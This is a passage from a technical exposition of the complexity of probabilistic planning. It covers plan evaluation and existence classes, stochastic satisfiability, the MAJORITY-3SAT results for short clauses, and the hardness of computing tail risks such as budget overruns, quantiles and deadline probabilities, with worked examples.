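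Writing φ as a conjunction of clauses takes one more adjustment. The clauses need auxiliary variables, say r of them, for the intermediate results of the computation. The other variables determine their values, so for each choice of the y variables the number N of satisfying assignments stays the same, while the total number grows from 2^l to 2^(l+r). To restore the test "more than half", we can add a variable w. If w is true, the original clauses apply. If w is false, the only requirement is that z₁ and the auxiliary variables are not all true, which holds for 2^(l+r) − 2^(l−1) assignments. The new total of satisfying assignments is

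N + 2^(l+r) − 2^(l−1),

out of 2^(l+r+1). This is more than half exactly when N is greater than 2^(l−1), which is the original condition.

### From yes or no to an actual plan

Littman and colleagues point out that polynomially many answers to the plan existence question are enough to construct a plan. For G, it takes three. The first answer is that a good enough plan exists, and the second is that one still exists if x₁ must be true. The third is that none exists if x₂ must be true as well, because the plan that sets both succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. So x₂ stays false, and the plan is set-x₁, evaluate.

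In other domains, we can fix a plan's first step by adding a step counter and putting the goal out of reach if the plan starts with any other action. We try each action in turn, asking whether a good enough plan still exists, until the answer is yes. Then we move to the next step. With ten actions and twenty steps, this takes at most 200 questions, although there are 10^20 sequences. If we first find the highest achievable probability by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds, the same procedure produces the best plan within the size bound.

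### Comparison with deterministic planning

In deterministic planning, every action has a certain effect. A program can check a short plan by simulating it once, so checking is in P, and deciding whether a short plan exists is NP-complete. Finding a plan adds a nondeterministic guess to checking it, and the same is true in probabilistic planning. Littman and colleagues observe that if evaluating plans is complete for a class C, deciding whether a good plan exists is usually complete for NP^C. In deterministic planning, C is P, and NP^P equals NP. In succinct probabilistic domains, C is PP, which gives NP^PP.

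Probabilistic planning differs from deterministic planning in how hard it is to check a plan. PP contains NP and coNP, so evaluating a fixed plan in a succinct probabilistic domain is at least as hard as finding a short plan in a deterministic one.

A fast method for evaluating every plan would also make finding plans fast. It would mean that PP equals P. Since PP contains NP, NP would equal P too, and NP^PP would shrink to NP^P = NP = P. This argument doesn't apply to deterministic planning, where checking a plan is already fast and finding one still seems to be hard.

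No one has proved that any two of the classes P, NP, PP, NP^PP and PSPACE differ, so finding a good enough plan could still turn out to be no harder than checking one.

### Flat domains, loops and unrestricted plans

The table shows Littman and colleagues' results for domains in which the agent observes the state, along with earlier results they cite for plans of any size. Every entry is a completeness result.

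| Plans allowed | Flat: evaluation | Flat: existence | Succinct: evaluation | Succinct: existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totally ordered or acyclic, bounded size | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Looping, bounded size | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any size, polynomially many steps | – | P | – | PSPACE |
| Unrestricted | – | P | – | EXP |

Limiting the plan's size makes plan existence easier to decide in succinct domains but harder in flat ones. When the agent can observe the state and the plan can be any size, dynamic programming finds the best action for every state of a flat domain in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is P-complete, and that it becomes NP-complete if the agent observes nothing. A plan with fewer steps than the domain has states must often take the same action in different states,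 like an agent that observes nothing.

In the NP-hardness proof for flat domains, the domain picks one of a formula's m clauses at random, and the plan then has to assign a value to each variable in turn. The plan has n + 2 steps for n variables, so it has no room for a separate branch for each clause. It therefore needs a single assignment that satisfies every clause to succeed with probability greater than 1 − 1/m.

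Evaluating a looping plan in a succinct domain is PSPACE-complete because a short loop can run for exponentially many steps. To prove hardness, Littman and colleagues build a domain with one deterministic action, which advances a machine with polynomial memory by one step. A plan that repeats this action until the machine accepts reaches the goal only if that happens, so evaluating the plan requires determining whether the machine accepts. Finding a looping plan is no harder, since a program with polynomial memory can try each short plan in turn. Unrestricted plans are harder because they may specify a different action for each of exponentially many states. Deciding whether a good enough one exists is EXP-complete, which makes it one of the few planning problems here that are provably intractable.

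Partial observation doesn't change the NP^PP result for short acyclic plans, but it makes a great difference for unrestricted ones. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved that deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with certainty is complete for doubly exponential time. Exact probabilities don't matter for certainty, so the planner only has to track the set of states the agent might be in, and there are finitely many such sets. With a threshold below 1, the planner has to consider probability distributions over states, of which there are infinitely many. Rintanen explains that longer and longer plans may keep raising the probability of success, with no general limit on their length. Earlier work had shown that the problem with such a threshold is undecidable (no algorithm solves every case), even for an agent that observes nothing.

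Evaluating a partially ordered plan can require a search, because the plan lists its steps but leaves some of their order open. In the beach example, such a plan might have three digs and two attempts at the castle, with at least two digs before each attempt. This allows only the two five-step sequences compared earlier, one of which is slightly better than the other. In a succinct domain, deciding whether the best order beats a threshold is NP^PP-complete, and deciding whether even the worst order does is coNP^PP-complete. Deciding whether the average over all permitted orders beats the threshold is only PP-complete, because a randomised program can pick an order at random.

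### Stochastic satisfiability

E-MAJSAT is a special case of stochastic satisfiability, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1985 as a game against nature. The variables of a formula are set in a fixed order, some by a player and the others at random, and the player sees all the earlier values before making each choice. The problem is to decide whether the player can make the formula true with probability above a threshold. This is ordinary satisfiability if the player sets every variable, and MAJSAT if every variable is random and the threshold is 1/2. It becomes E-MAJSAT if the player sets the first k variables and the rest are random.

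If the player and chance may alternate any number of times, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The order of their moves can change the probability of success, as it does for the formula F. If the player must choose x₁ first, the probability of satisfying F is 1/2. If chance sets x₃ first, the player can give x₁ the same value. F is then always true when x₃ is true, and true with probability 1/2 when x₃ is false, so the overall probability rises to 3/4. A complete strategy may need a different choice for every sequence of earlier coin tosses, so this version matches the table's row for plans of any size with polynomially many steps.

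Littman, Majercik and Pitassi (2001), in *Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, propose that this problem can be used in probabilistic domains the way satisfiability is used in deterministic ones. They relate it to planning and to inference in Bayesian networks, present algorithms for solving it, and test them on random formulas. Some exact planners use the same translation.

### Counting plans is a different problem

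The number of plans doesn't determine how likely any of them is to succeed. On the beach, three of the eight sequences of three actions succeed with probability greater than 1/2, but that count doesn't determine the best sequence's probability of success.

*Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher et al., 2025) studies plan counting in deterministic planning, where every plan is certain to succeed. For plans of polynomially bounded length, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete and counting them is #P-complete. In the paper's example, a researcher has to wake up, travel to a conference and give a talk, and can choose to get ready first. One of the two plans includes getting ready, so the paper gives that action a probability of 1/2. This probability is the share of plans that contain the action, not a chance of success.

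The tool Planalyst translates a planning task into a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond one to one to the task's plans, and then counts those assignments. With plans allowed to be up to 1.5 times a reference length, Planalyst finished counting for 170 of 1,094 benchmark tasks, while the better of two planners that list plans individually finished 112. Some tasks had more than 10^21 plans. Evaluating a probabilistic plan also reduces to counting satisfying assignments, but the variables that differ between those assignments represent random events, whereas in Planalyst's formulas they represent the planner's choices.

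## How the answer depends on the threshold and the form of the model

Whether a plan beats a threshold is one of several questions a reviewer might ask about it, and some of the others are easier.

| Question about a fixed plan in a succinct domain | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can it succeed at all? | NP-complete |
| Is it certain to succeed? | coNP-complete |
| Does it succeed with probability greater than θ? | PP-complete |
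| What is its exact probability of success? | #P-hard |

The evaluate action, which gives random values to a formula's variables and then tests the formula, also yields the first two results. A plan that takes this action once can succeed exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so the first question, whether success is possible, is NP-hard. If we change the goal to "the formula came out false", the plan is certain to succeed exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so the second question, whether success is certain, is coNP-hard. The two questions are also in NP and coNP respectively, because one successful course of events proves that success is possible, and one failure proves that it isn't certain. Both answers depend only on which outcomes have a probability above zero, so they stay the same if the modeller misjudges how large those probabilities are.

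The first question is also plan evaluation with θ = 0, so the difficulty can depend on the threshold. It depends on the form of the model too.

### An easy case: short clauses and a fixed threshold

*MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) proves that a program can quickly decide whether at least a given share of all assignments satisfy a formula, if the share is a fixed rational number between 0 and 1 and each clause has at most k literals, for some fixed k. A literal is a variable or its negation. The program's running time grows in proportion to the formula's length, whereas earlier methods took exponential time.

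Few people expected this, because satisfiability and many related problems are as hard with three-literal clauses as with clauses of any length. Tantau (2022), in *On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas*, counts at least fifteen papers from the previous twenty years that conjectured or claimed that the three-literal version of MAJSAT was hard.

The algorithm is simplest for two-literal clauses and a threshold of 1/2:

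1. Go through the clauses and collect each one that shares no variables with those already collected.
2. A random assignment satisfies each collected clause with probability at most 3/4, independently of the others. If there are three or more, the probability of satisfying the formula is at most (3/4)³, or about 0.42, and the answer is no.
3. Otherwise, the collected clauses have at most four variables between them, and every other clause contains at least one of these. Try each of the ways to satisfy the collected clauses, of which there are at most nine. What remains of the formula is a list of single literals, and counting the assignments that satisfy such a list is trivial.
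4. Add up the counts and compare the total with half of all assignments.

In the earlier formula F = (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), both clauses contain x₁, so the program collects only the first. Three settings of x₁ and x₂ satisfy that clause. In the two with x₁ true, x₃ must also be true, so each gives one satisfying assignment. In the third, x₁ and x₂ are both false and x₃ can have either value, which gives two more. Four of the eight assignments therefore satisfy F, so the answer to "at least half" is yes.

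For three-literal clauses, the corresponding probability is 7/8, and the program can answer no once it has collected six clauses, because (7/8)⁶ is about 0.449. With five or fewer, there are at most 7⁵ = 16,807 ways to satisfy them, and each leaves a formula with two-literal clauses. The program then collects separate clauses from each of these smaller formulas. If every collection is small, it can count the satisfying assignments exactly, as before.

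The answer can still be yes when one smaller formula contains a large collection. Suppose the literal x appears in every clause of the original formula. Setting x to true satisfies every clause, so at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula, even if none of those with x false do. Akmal and Williams therefore first check whether a single literal appears in every clause, and answer yes if one does.

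After that check, a large collection does prove that the answer is no. The original formula may already have had three two-literal clauses that share no variables, which are enough to rule out a share of one half. Otherwise, some literal ℓ appears in at least eight clauses that have no other variables in common. This pattern is called a sunflower, with ℓ as its core. If ℓ is false, the other literals must satisfy all eight clauses, which has probability at most (3/4)⁸, or about 0.10. If ℓ is true, there is still a clause without ℓ to satisfy, with probability at most 7/8. The average is about 0.488, below one half.

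For lower thresholds and longer clauses, the program looks for large sunflowers, whose cores may now have several literals. It replaces all the clauses that contain a core with the core. This loses only the assignments that satisfied the old clauses without satisfying the core, and there are very few of them if the sunflower is large. Once no large sunflower remains, the program can express the share of satisfying assignments as a sum of a limited number of powers of two. Any such sum below the threshold is below it by at least some fixed margin. The program only uses sunflowers large enough to keep the share of lost assignments smaller than that margin, so adding them back couldn't bring the sum up to the threshold.

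The algorithm is not practical in this form. The paper's deliberately loose analysis gives a constant factor above 10^118 for three-literal clauses and a threshold of 1/2. For lower thresholds, the bound is a tower of exponentials that gets taller as the threshold falls.

### "At least half" and "more than half"

In general, "at least half" and "more than half" are equally hard because a slight shift of the threshold turns one question into the other. This shift is not possible with short clauses. For a formula with n variables, "more than half" means "at least 1/2 + 1/2^n", a threshold that changes with the size of the formula. Akmal and Williams prove that, for clauses of at most k literals, "more than half" is in P for k up to 3 but NP-complete from k = 4 on.

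A construction by Tantau explains the jump. Take a formula with three-literal clauses, and add the same new variable a to every clause. If a is true, the new formula is true. If a is false, the original formula remains. So if a share p of assignments satisfies the original, the new share is

1/2 + p/2.

Adding the same new variable to every clause of a three-literal formula produces a four-literal formula. At least half of all assignments satisfy the new formula, but more than half do only if the original formula is satisfiable, and deciding that is NP-complete. The same step turns two-literal clauses into three-literal ones, but satisfiability with two-literal clauses is in P, so this doesn't show that deciding whether more than half of assignments satisfy a formula is hard for three-literal clauses.

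Tantau went on to classify the problem "more than δ" for every k and every threshold δ. It is always in one of three categories:

- NP-complete.
- Complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with only a logarithmic amount of memory. NL lies inside P.
- In AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve, which are easier still.

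The problem is NP-complete if some formula with at most k literals per clause has exactly the share δ and also has a clause with room for three more literals, as long as the formula's longer clauses don't already imply that clause. We can then attach a three-literal formula to it, much as in the construction with a. If there is only ever room for two more literals, the problem is NL-complete. In all other cases it is in AC⁰. For k = 4, this gives:

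| Threshold δ | Deciding whether the share is more than δ |
|---|---|
| 15/16 | in AC⁰ |
| 3/4 | NL-complete |
| 1/2 | NP-complete |
| 63/128 | NL-complete |
| 15/32 | NP-complete |
| 1/3 | in AC⁰ |

The share of assignments that satisfy a formula is always a whole number divided by a power of two, so it can never equal 1/3. "More than 1/3" therefore means the same as "at least 1/3", which is easy to decide. The same is true of thresholds such as 0.3 or 0.9. At a threshold of 1/2, the hard part is telling whether the share is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. Deciding whether exactly half of the assignments satisfy a formula is coNP-complete for k = 4.

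The classification relies on gaps between the possible shares. With two-literal clauses, the possible shares above 1/2 are 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and so on, approaching 1/2. A share of exactly 1/2 is also possible, but none lies between 15/32 and 1/2. Tantau proved that for every fixed k there is a gap just below every number. Replacing a large sunflower with its core lowers the share by less than the gap below δ, so a share of at least δ stays at least δ. This gives a simpler algorithm than the original one.

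The gaps also mean that every formula whose share is below δ has a short proof of this, namely a set of at most C of its clauses whose share is already below δ. C depends only on k and δ, but it may be enormous. If the clauses are requirements that a plan must meet, a reviewer could reject the plan by pointing to just the requirements in that set.

### Finding a plan when clauses are short

Short clauses also make it easier to search for a plan. In E-MAJSAT, the planner sets some variables and chance sets the rest. Akmal and Williams prove that the "at least half" version is in P for two-literal clauses and NP-complete, rather than NP^PP-complete, for clauses of any fixed length k ≥ 3.

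Deciding whether a good enough plan exists is in NP because a program can guess values for the planner's variables and then run the threshold algorithm on what remains. The hardness proof adds one clause, (y or z), where y and z are random variables, to any formula over the planner's variables. If the planner can satisfy the original formula, the best probability is 3/4. Otherwise it is zero. Finding a good enough plan is therefore no harder than finding a short plan in a deterministic domain, and a satisfiability solver could in principle replace a model counter.

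With two-literal clauses, a plan that meets the threshold can force very few of the random variables to take a particular value. A plan that forces two of them has a probability of success of at most 1/4, so at a threshold of 1/2 the program only has to consider plans that force one or none.

Akmal and Williams also conjectured that for every fixed k, it is easy to decide whether at least half of the planner's choices give a probability of at least one half. Tantau proved this.

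### Why splitting long clauses doesn't help

The proof that plan evaluation is PP-complete uses clauses of any length. We can split long clauses into short ones by adding variables, but this changes the threshold. Take the clause

(a or b or c or d),

and let a new variable y stand for "a or b". Four shorter clauses replace the original:

(not y or a or b), (y or not a), (y or not b), (y or c or d).

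The first three make y true exactly when a or b is true. Each assignment to the original four variables then allows only one value of y, so the number of satisfying assignments stays the same.

| | Original clause | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 4 | 5 |
| All assignments | 16 | 32 |
| Satisfying assignments | 15 | 15 |
| Share | 15/16 | 15/32 |
| Threshold equivalent to the original 1/2 | 8/16 = 1/2 | 8/32 = 1/4 |

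Each new variable halves the share of satisfying assignments, so keeping the threshold at 1/2 would change the answer from yes to no. After m additions, the correct threshold is 1/2^(m+1). Splitting a clause with w literals into three-literal clauses takes w − 3 new variables, so a formula with a hundred ten-literal clauses needs 700 new variables and a threshold of 1/2^701. The easy case requires a threshold that stays fixed as formulas grow, and the known bound on the running time becomes impractically large long before the threshold gets this small.

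A shorter split of the clause, into (a or b or y) and (not y or c or d), preserves satisfiability but not the number of satisfying assignments. Nine of the original satisfying assignments now allow both values of y, so 24 of the 32 assignments satisfy the new formula.

The problem becomes hard again when the threshold shrinks as the formula grows. Akmal and Williams cite an earlier result that it is PP-complete to decide whether a formula with n variables and three-literal clauses has at least 2^(n/3) satisfying assignments.

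Even one long clause can make the fixed-threshold problem hard. Take a formula with one clause of unlimited length. If its other clauses have at most two literals each, a program can decide in polynomial time whether at least half of all assignments satisfy it. With a limit of three literals the problem is NP-hard, and with any higher fixed limit it is PP-complete. One reason is that a long clause can separate a share of exactly one half from any larger share. Adding the clause (y₁ or y₂ or … or yₙ), with n new variables, to a formula with n variables multiplies the share of satisfying assignments by 1 − 1/2^n. A share of exactly one half then drops just below one half, while any larger share stays above it.

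Restricting a domain to simple rules doesn't make plan evaluation easy either. We can rewrite the evaluate action so that it works out each clause two values at a time and combines the clauses one by one. Each decision tree then reads at most two other variables. The action computes the intermediate variables instead of choosing them at random, so the plan's probability of success is still the share of assignments that satisfy the original formula, and the question remains PP-complete at θ = 1/2.

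### Which plans the easy case covers

The easy case covers plans that succeed if they meet every condition on a list, where each condition depends on at most k independent coin tosses. Akmal and Williams point out that their results hold for any constraints on at most k Boolean variables, not just clauses. Several tosses can therefore represent one event with a probability such as 5/8.

Some short plans with several steps have this form. Suppose a plan is a fixed sequence of h actions, and each new value depends on at most d values from before the action and on b coin tosses. After h actions, a variable depends on at most

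b(1 + d + d² + … + d^(h−1))

tosses. With b = 1, d = 2 and h = 3, this is seven tosses, so a condition on three variables depends on at most 21. The number grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so the result covers only plans with a fixed, small number of steps.

The earlier example of a plant after a storm also fits if at most three components can perform each safety function. Each component has an even chance of surviving, so each function is unavailable with probability at least 1/8. If six functions share no components, the plant starts successfully less than half the time. A plant with a long list of functions can start successfully at least half the time only if nearly all of them depend on a few shared components.

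The method is much less useful when components are reliable. Suppose each function has two components of its own, and each component fails with probability 1/1024. A function is unavailable only if both fail, which has a probability of about one in a million. It would take more than 700,000 such functions to bring the chance of a successful start below one half. In any real plant, the program would therefore never stop early with the answer no, and it would have far too many cases to try one by one.

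If a plan succeeds when any one of several routes works, the roles of "at least" and "more than" are reversed. Such a plan fails when every route is blocked, so its failure is a list of conditions that must all hold. The plan succeeds at least half the time exactly when it does not fail more than half the time. Deciding whether it succeeds at least half the time is coNP-complete if a route can involve four coin tosses.

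### Exact probabilities are still hard to compute

Valiant proved in 1979 that counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete even when every clause has two literals. But with such clauses, the hard cases are those where only a very small share of assignments satisfies the formula. When the share is above the threshold, the two-literal algorithm also outputs the exact count. At a threshold of 1%, it tries at most 3^16 (about 43 million) cases, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

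With three-literal clauses, the exact share can be hard to compute even when it is above one half. If we add the variable a to every clause of a two-literal formula whose share is p, the new share is again 1/2 + p/2, so we could work out p from its exact value.

No one has proved that exact counting for short clauses takes exponential time. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) analyses a method, attributed to the AI company Anthropic, that is claimed to take less than exponential time on formulas with three-literal clauses. Even if the claim is correct, the method would have little practical use. With one clause per variable, the lowest crossover point in the paper's table for counting is about 2^417 clauses, far more than any computer could store.

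Exact counting is hard because of the later digits. Akmal and Williams show that for fixed k and t, a program can find the first t binary digits of the share in linear time by answering one threshold question per digit. Ten digits determine the probability to within 1/1024.

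## Proofs about cost overruns, deadlines and other tail risks

When a model lists every state, a computer can quickly find the probability that a plan ends in a goal state. But many risk figures concern a total that builds up during the plan, such as money spent or time taken. A tail probability is the probability that such a total exceeds a stated limit, and computing it exactly can be hard even if the model has very few states.

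Suppose a project has four possible extra costs of 3, 5, 8 and 9, and each arises with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The expected total is half of 25, or 12.5. To find the probability that the total exceeds 15, we have to count the combinations that exceed it:

- 8 + 9 = 17
- 3 + 5 + 8 = 16
- 3 + 5 + 9 = 17
- 3 + 8 + 9 = 20
- 5 + 8 + 9 = 22
- 3 + 5 + 8 + 9 = 25

These are six of the sixteen combinations, so the probability is 0.375. With fifty costs there would be about 10^15 combinations.

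### Why the mean and the variance are easy

The expected total is the sum of the expected costs, whether or not the costs are independent. If they are independent, their variances also add. A cost c that arises with probability 1/2 has variance c²/4, so the total of four such independent costs of 3, 5, 8 and 9 has variance (9 + 25 + 64 + 81)/4 = 44.75.

In a model where the costs depend on the state, we can work backwards from the end. Let m(s) be the expected remaining cost from state s, and let q(s) be the expected square of that cost. If a step has probability p, costs k and leads to state s′, then

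m(s) = Σ p × (k + m(s′)),

q(s) = Σ p × (k² + 2k × m(s′) + q(s′)),

where the sums run over the possible steps. The variance is q(s) − m(s)². Each state needs only two numbers, however many different totals are possible. If the model has cycles, these formulas become linear equations, which a computer can also solve in polynomial time.

This works only if the model lists its states, since evaluating an expected reward in a succinct domain is already PP-complete. Variance is also harder to handle when there is a policy to choose. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) shows that checking whether the expected reward minus a multiple of the variance exceeds a threshold is in P when there are no choices, but deciding whether some policy achieves this is EXPTIME-hard.

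A total's mean and variance bound its tail probability but do not determine it. If the mean is 12.5 and the variance is 44.75, then by Cantelli's inequality the total reaches 16 with probability at most 44.75/(44.75 + 3.5²), or about 0.785. The true probability in this example is 0.375, less than half the bound.

### The cost problem for acyclic chains

In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) studied this question for cost chains. A cost chain is a list of states with no choices to make, in which each transition has a probability and a cost. The costs are non-negative whole numbers written in binary, and the chain reaches a final state with probability 1. The cost problem is to decide whether the total cost meets a condition with probability at least τ. The condition may be a single limit, "at most B", or a combination of such limits. The four-cost example is a five-state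 chain in which each step incurs either the next cost or no cost.

Haase and Kiefer prove that the cost problem is in PP for acyclic chains, which never return to a state before they finish. The simulation argument for plans still works if the program also keeps a running total of the cost. Haase and Kiefer also prove that the problem is PP-hard under polynomial-time Turing reductions, even with a single limit. A Turing reduction may use the answers to many instances of the cost problem, whereas the earlier reduction from MAJSAT produced a single plan to evaluate. A fast method for the cost problem would still give a fast method for every problem in PP.

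The hardness proof starts from the K-th largest subset problem, which asks whether at least K subsets of a list of numbers each sum to at most B. For the list 3, 5, 8 and 9 with B = 15, the answer is yes for K = 10 and no for K = 11. With n numbers, this is equivalent to asking whether the corresponding chain stays within B with probability at least K/2^n.

This problem had long been known to be NP-hard. Haase and Kiefer (2015) proved in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* that it is PP-complete under Turing reductions. They use an earlier result that a program can turn a formula into a list of numbers and a target T, so that the number of subsets that add up to exactly T equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

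When every clause has two literals, a simple construction does this. Each number has one digit for each variable and one for each clause. For the earlier formula F = (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), the numbers are:

| Meaning | Number |
|---|---|
| x₁ is true | 10010 |
| x₁ is false | 10001 |
| x₂ is true | 01000 |
| x₂ is false | 01010 |
| x₃ is true | 00101 |
| x₃ is false | 00100 |
| Spare for the first clause | 00010 |
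| Spare for the second clause | 00001 |
| Target | 11122 |

To match the first three digits of the target, a subset must contain exactly one number for each variable. The last two digits check the clauses. A clause with two true literals reaches 2 by itself, a clause with one needs its spare, and a clause with none can't get beyond 1. No column can add up to more than 3, so no digit carries into the next. Therefore exactly four of the 256 subsets add up to 11,122, one for each satisfying assignment of F.

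The K-th largest subset problem concerns totals up to a limit, so counting the subsets that total exactly 11,122 requires a subtraction. Binary search over K shows that 139 subsets total at most 11,122 and 135 total at most 11,121, which leaves 4. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete even when every clause has two literals, so this construction shows that computing an exact tail probability is #P-hard.

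### Small costs and rounding

The costs in this proof have as many digits as the formula has variables and clauses together. If the costs are small whole numbers, a table gives the exact answer quickly. Let N(i, b) be the number of subsets of the first i costs with a total of at most b. Each subset either leaves out the i-th cost, c_i, or includes it, so

N(i, b) = N(i−1, b) + N(i−1, b − c_i),

where the last term is zero if b is less than c_i. In the example, seven subsets of 3, 5 and 8 have a total of at most 15, and three have a total of at most 15 − 9 = 6. That makes ten subsets of all four costs within the limit, and so six above it.

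The table has one row for each cost and one column for each amount up to the budget B. The same idea works for general chains if we record the current state together with the amount spent so far. The work is then polynomial in B itself, but B can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write it.

This is rarely an obstacle for an ordinary budget. With a hundred independent costs, all in whole euros, and a budget of ten million euros, the table takes about a billion additions, which a computer can do in seconds. A formula with 100 variables and 300 two-literal clauses would produce costs with 400 digits, far larger than those in any real budget.

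If the amounts are too finely divided, the reviewer can round them. Rounding every cost up can't lower the probability of an overrun, and rounding every cost down can't raise it, so the exact probability lies between the two results. In the example, rounding up to even numbers gives costs of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and seven of the sixteen totals exceed 15. Rounding down gives 2, 4, 8 and 8, and four totals exceed 15. The true figure of 6/16 lies between 4/16 and 7/16, and finer units would narrow the gap. A succinct domain may still have too many states for such a table, even if its costs are small.

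### What cycles and choices add

Suppose each attempt at a repair costs 1 and works with probability 1/2, and the crew keeps trying until one works. The probability that the cost exceeds B is 1/2^B. If B is a billion, writing B takes 30 binary digits, but writing this probability in full takes a billion. A simulation can also run for exponentially many steps, so the argument that the cost problem is in PP no longer applies.

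Haase and Kiefer show that the cost problem for chains with cycles is in PSPACE and is at least as hard as a problem called PosSLP. The input to PosSLP is an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that starts from 0 and 1, and the task is to decide whether the final result is positive. Carrying out the operations can take exponential time, because even a short list can produce enormous numbers. For example, starting from 2 and squaring thirty times gives a number with more than 300 million decimal digits. PosSLP lies in the counting hierarchy, which is built from PP the way the polynomial hierarchy is built from NP.

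The proof first rewrites the question as a comparison between two numbers, each computed using only additions and multiplications. It then builds a chain for each number, in which the probability of a particular total cost is proportional to that number. The chain branches for an addition and runs one part after another for a multiplication. Cycles can arise when the chain reuses a part. The proof then uses a fair coin to choose between the two chains and a condition on the total cost to test which number is larger. This condition combines several limits, so the PosSLP result, unlike the PP-hardness result for acyclic chains, is not proved for a single limit. Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem is PSPACE-complete.

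If a planner can choose actions along the way, the best choice can depend on the cost so far. In one example, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The planner then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. The certain cost has the lower mean, but always choosing it keeps the total within budget with probability 1/2, as does always gambling. The best strategy is to accept the certain cost after spending 1 and gamble after spending 3, which keeps the total within budget with probability 3/4.

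The best action can depend on how much the planner has already spent, and there may be exponentially many possible amounts. Deciding whether some strategy stays within budget with probability at least τ is PSPACE-complete for acyclic processes, even with a single limit. If the best strategy depended only on the state, the problem would be in NP^PP, like plan existence. With cycles and combinations of limits, it is EXP-complete.

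### Quantiles, deviations and conditional value at risk

Risk analysts also use other summaries of a total. The table gives their values for the four costs and shows how hard they are to compute exactly in an acyclic chain with costs written in binary. The hardness results again use Turing reductions.

| Measure | Four-cost example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5 | polynomial time |
| Variance | 44.75 | polynomial time |
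| Smallest budget that is enough with probability at least 0.9 | 22 | PP-hard |
| Mean absolute deviation | 5.5 | PP-hard |
| Expected overrun above 15 | 1.6875 | PP-hard |
| Average of the worst 6/16 of outcomes | 19.5 | PP-hard |

The smallest sufficient budget is a quantile, known in finance as value at risk. Anyone who can solve the cost problem quickly can find this budget by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets. Conversely, comparing the quantile with B shows whether a budget of B is enough.

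In the August 2026 preprint *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian prove that computing an exact quantile of the total reward for a fixed policy is PP-hard under Turing reductions, even in a process with two states and one action. At every stage the process moves to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. State 0 earns nothing, and state 1 earns a reward that depends on the stage. For the four-cost example, the rewards at successive stages would be 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25. The total reward is at most 15/25 with probability 10/16, so the quantile at level 19/32 is at most 15/25 and the quantile at level 21/32 is more than 15/25.

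The theorem requires that the rewards be able to change from stage to stage. If they were the same at every stage, the total would depend only on how many times the process was in state 1, and its distribution would be easy to compute. The theorem also assumes that the quantile level is part of the input and may have as many binary digits as there are stages. In cost chains, choosing a round level doesn't make the problem easier, because an extra random step at the start can turn a question about any level into one about 1/2.

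The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the total reward and its mean. Baier and colleagues studied it as an alternative to the variance, because penalising variance can make it optimal to turn down further reward after collecting a lot. Their Theorem 3.9 shows that it is PP-hard under Turing reductions to decide whether the mean absolute deviation of the total reward in an acyclic Markov chain with non-negative whole-number rewards is at least a given rational number.

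The four costs illustrate how to calculate a tail probability from average deviations. The average distance of their total from 15 is 5.875, and its average distance from 15.5 is 6. Moving the reference point up by 1/2 adds 1/2 to the distance of every total up to 15 and subtracts 1/2 from the distance of every higher total. The increase of 0.125 is therefore half the difference between the probabilities of staying within 15 and exceeding it. That difference is 0.25, so the probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375. The actual proof alters the chain so that its mean equals first one reference point and then the other.

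Baier and colleagues also penalize falling short of a fixed threshold t by subtracting the expected shortfall from the expected reward. Their Theorem 5.4 shows that comparing the result with a given number is again PP-hard for acyclic chains. For costs, the expected overrun takes the place of the expected shortfall. In the example, the expected overrun is 27/16 for a threshold of 15 and 21/16 for a threshold of 16. The difference, 6/16, is exactly the probability that the total exceeds 15.

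They also give an algorithm that finds the best policy for this penalty in time polynomial in the size of the model and the numerical value of t. The algorithm records the reward collected so far, like the table for small costs. In their largest reported test, a model with about 18 million states grew to about 240 million at t = 13, and the computation took about 40 minutes.

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst outcomes up to a given share, such as the worst 5%. Neither of these papers has a theorem about evaluating it exactly, but this is also PP-hard when the share is part of the input, because subtraction gives an exact quantile from two exact values of the conditional value at risk. In the example, the six worst totals average 19.5 and the five worst average 20.2, so the sixth-worst total is 6 × 19.5 − 5 × 20.2 = 16. A fast method for conditional value at risk would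 therefore give a fast method for quantiles. In cost chains, the problem is still hard when the share is fixed at 5%, because an extra first step that sometimes leads to a very high or very low cost can shift the share as required.

### Deadlines

When tasks are done one after another, their total time is also a sum. Haase and Kiefer consider a path through a communication network whose links have independent random delays, each with finitely many possible whole-number values. Deciding whether the total delay is at most D with probability at least τ is PP-complete under Turing reductions.

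Plans often also run some tasks in parallel. *Estimating the Probability of Meeting a Deadline in Hierarchical Plans* (Cohen, Shimony and Weiss, 2015) represents such a plan as a tree. The leaves are tasks with independent random durations, and every other node combines its parts in sequence or in parallel. A sequence node takes the total time of its parts, and a parallel node takes as long as its slowest part.

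In their example, each of five tasks takes 1 unit of time with probability 1/4 and 4 units with probability 3/4. The plan runs a and b in parallel, then c, d and e in sequence. The parallel pair takes 1 unit with probability 1/16 and 4 units otherwise. Combining this with the other three tasks gives:

| Total duration | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1/1024 |
| 7 | 24/1024 |
| 10 | 162/1024 |
| 13 | 432/1024 |
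| 16 | 405/1024 |

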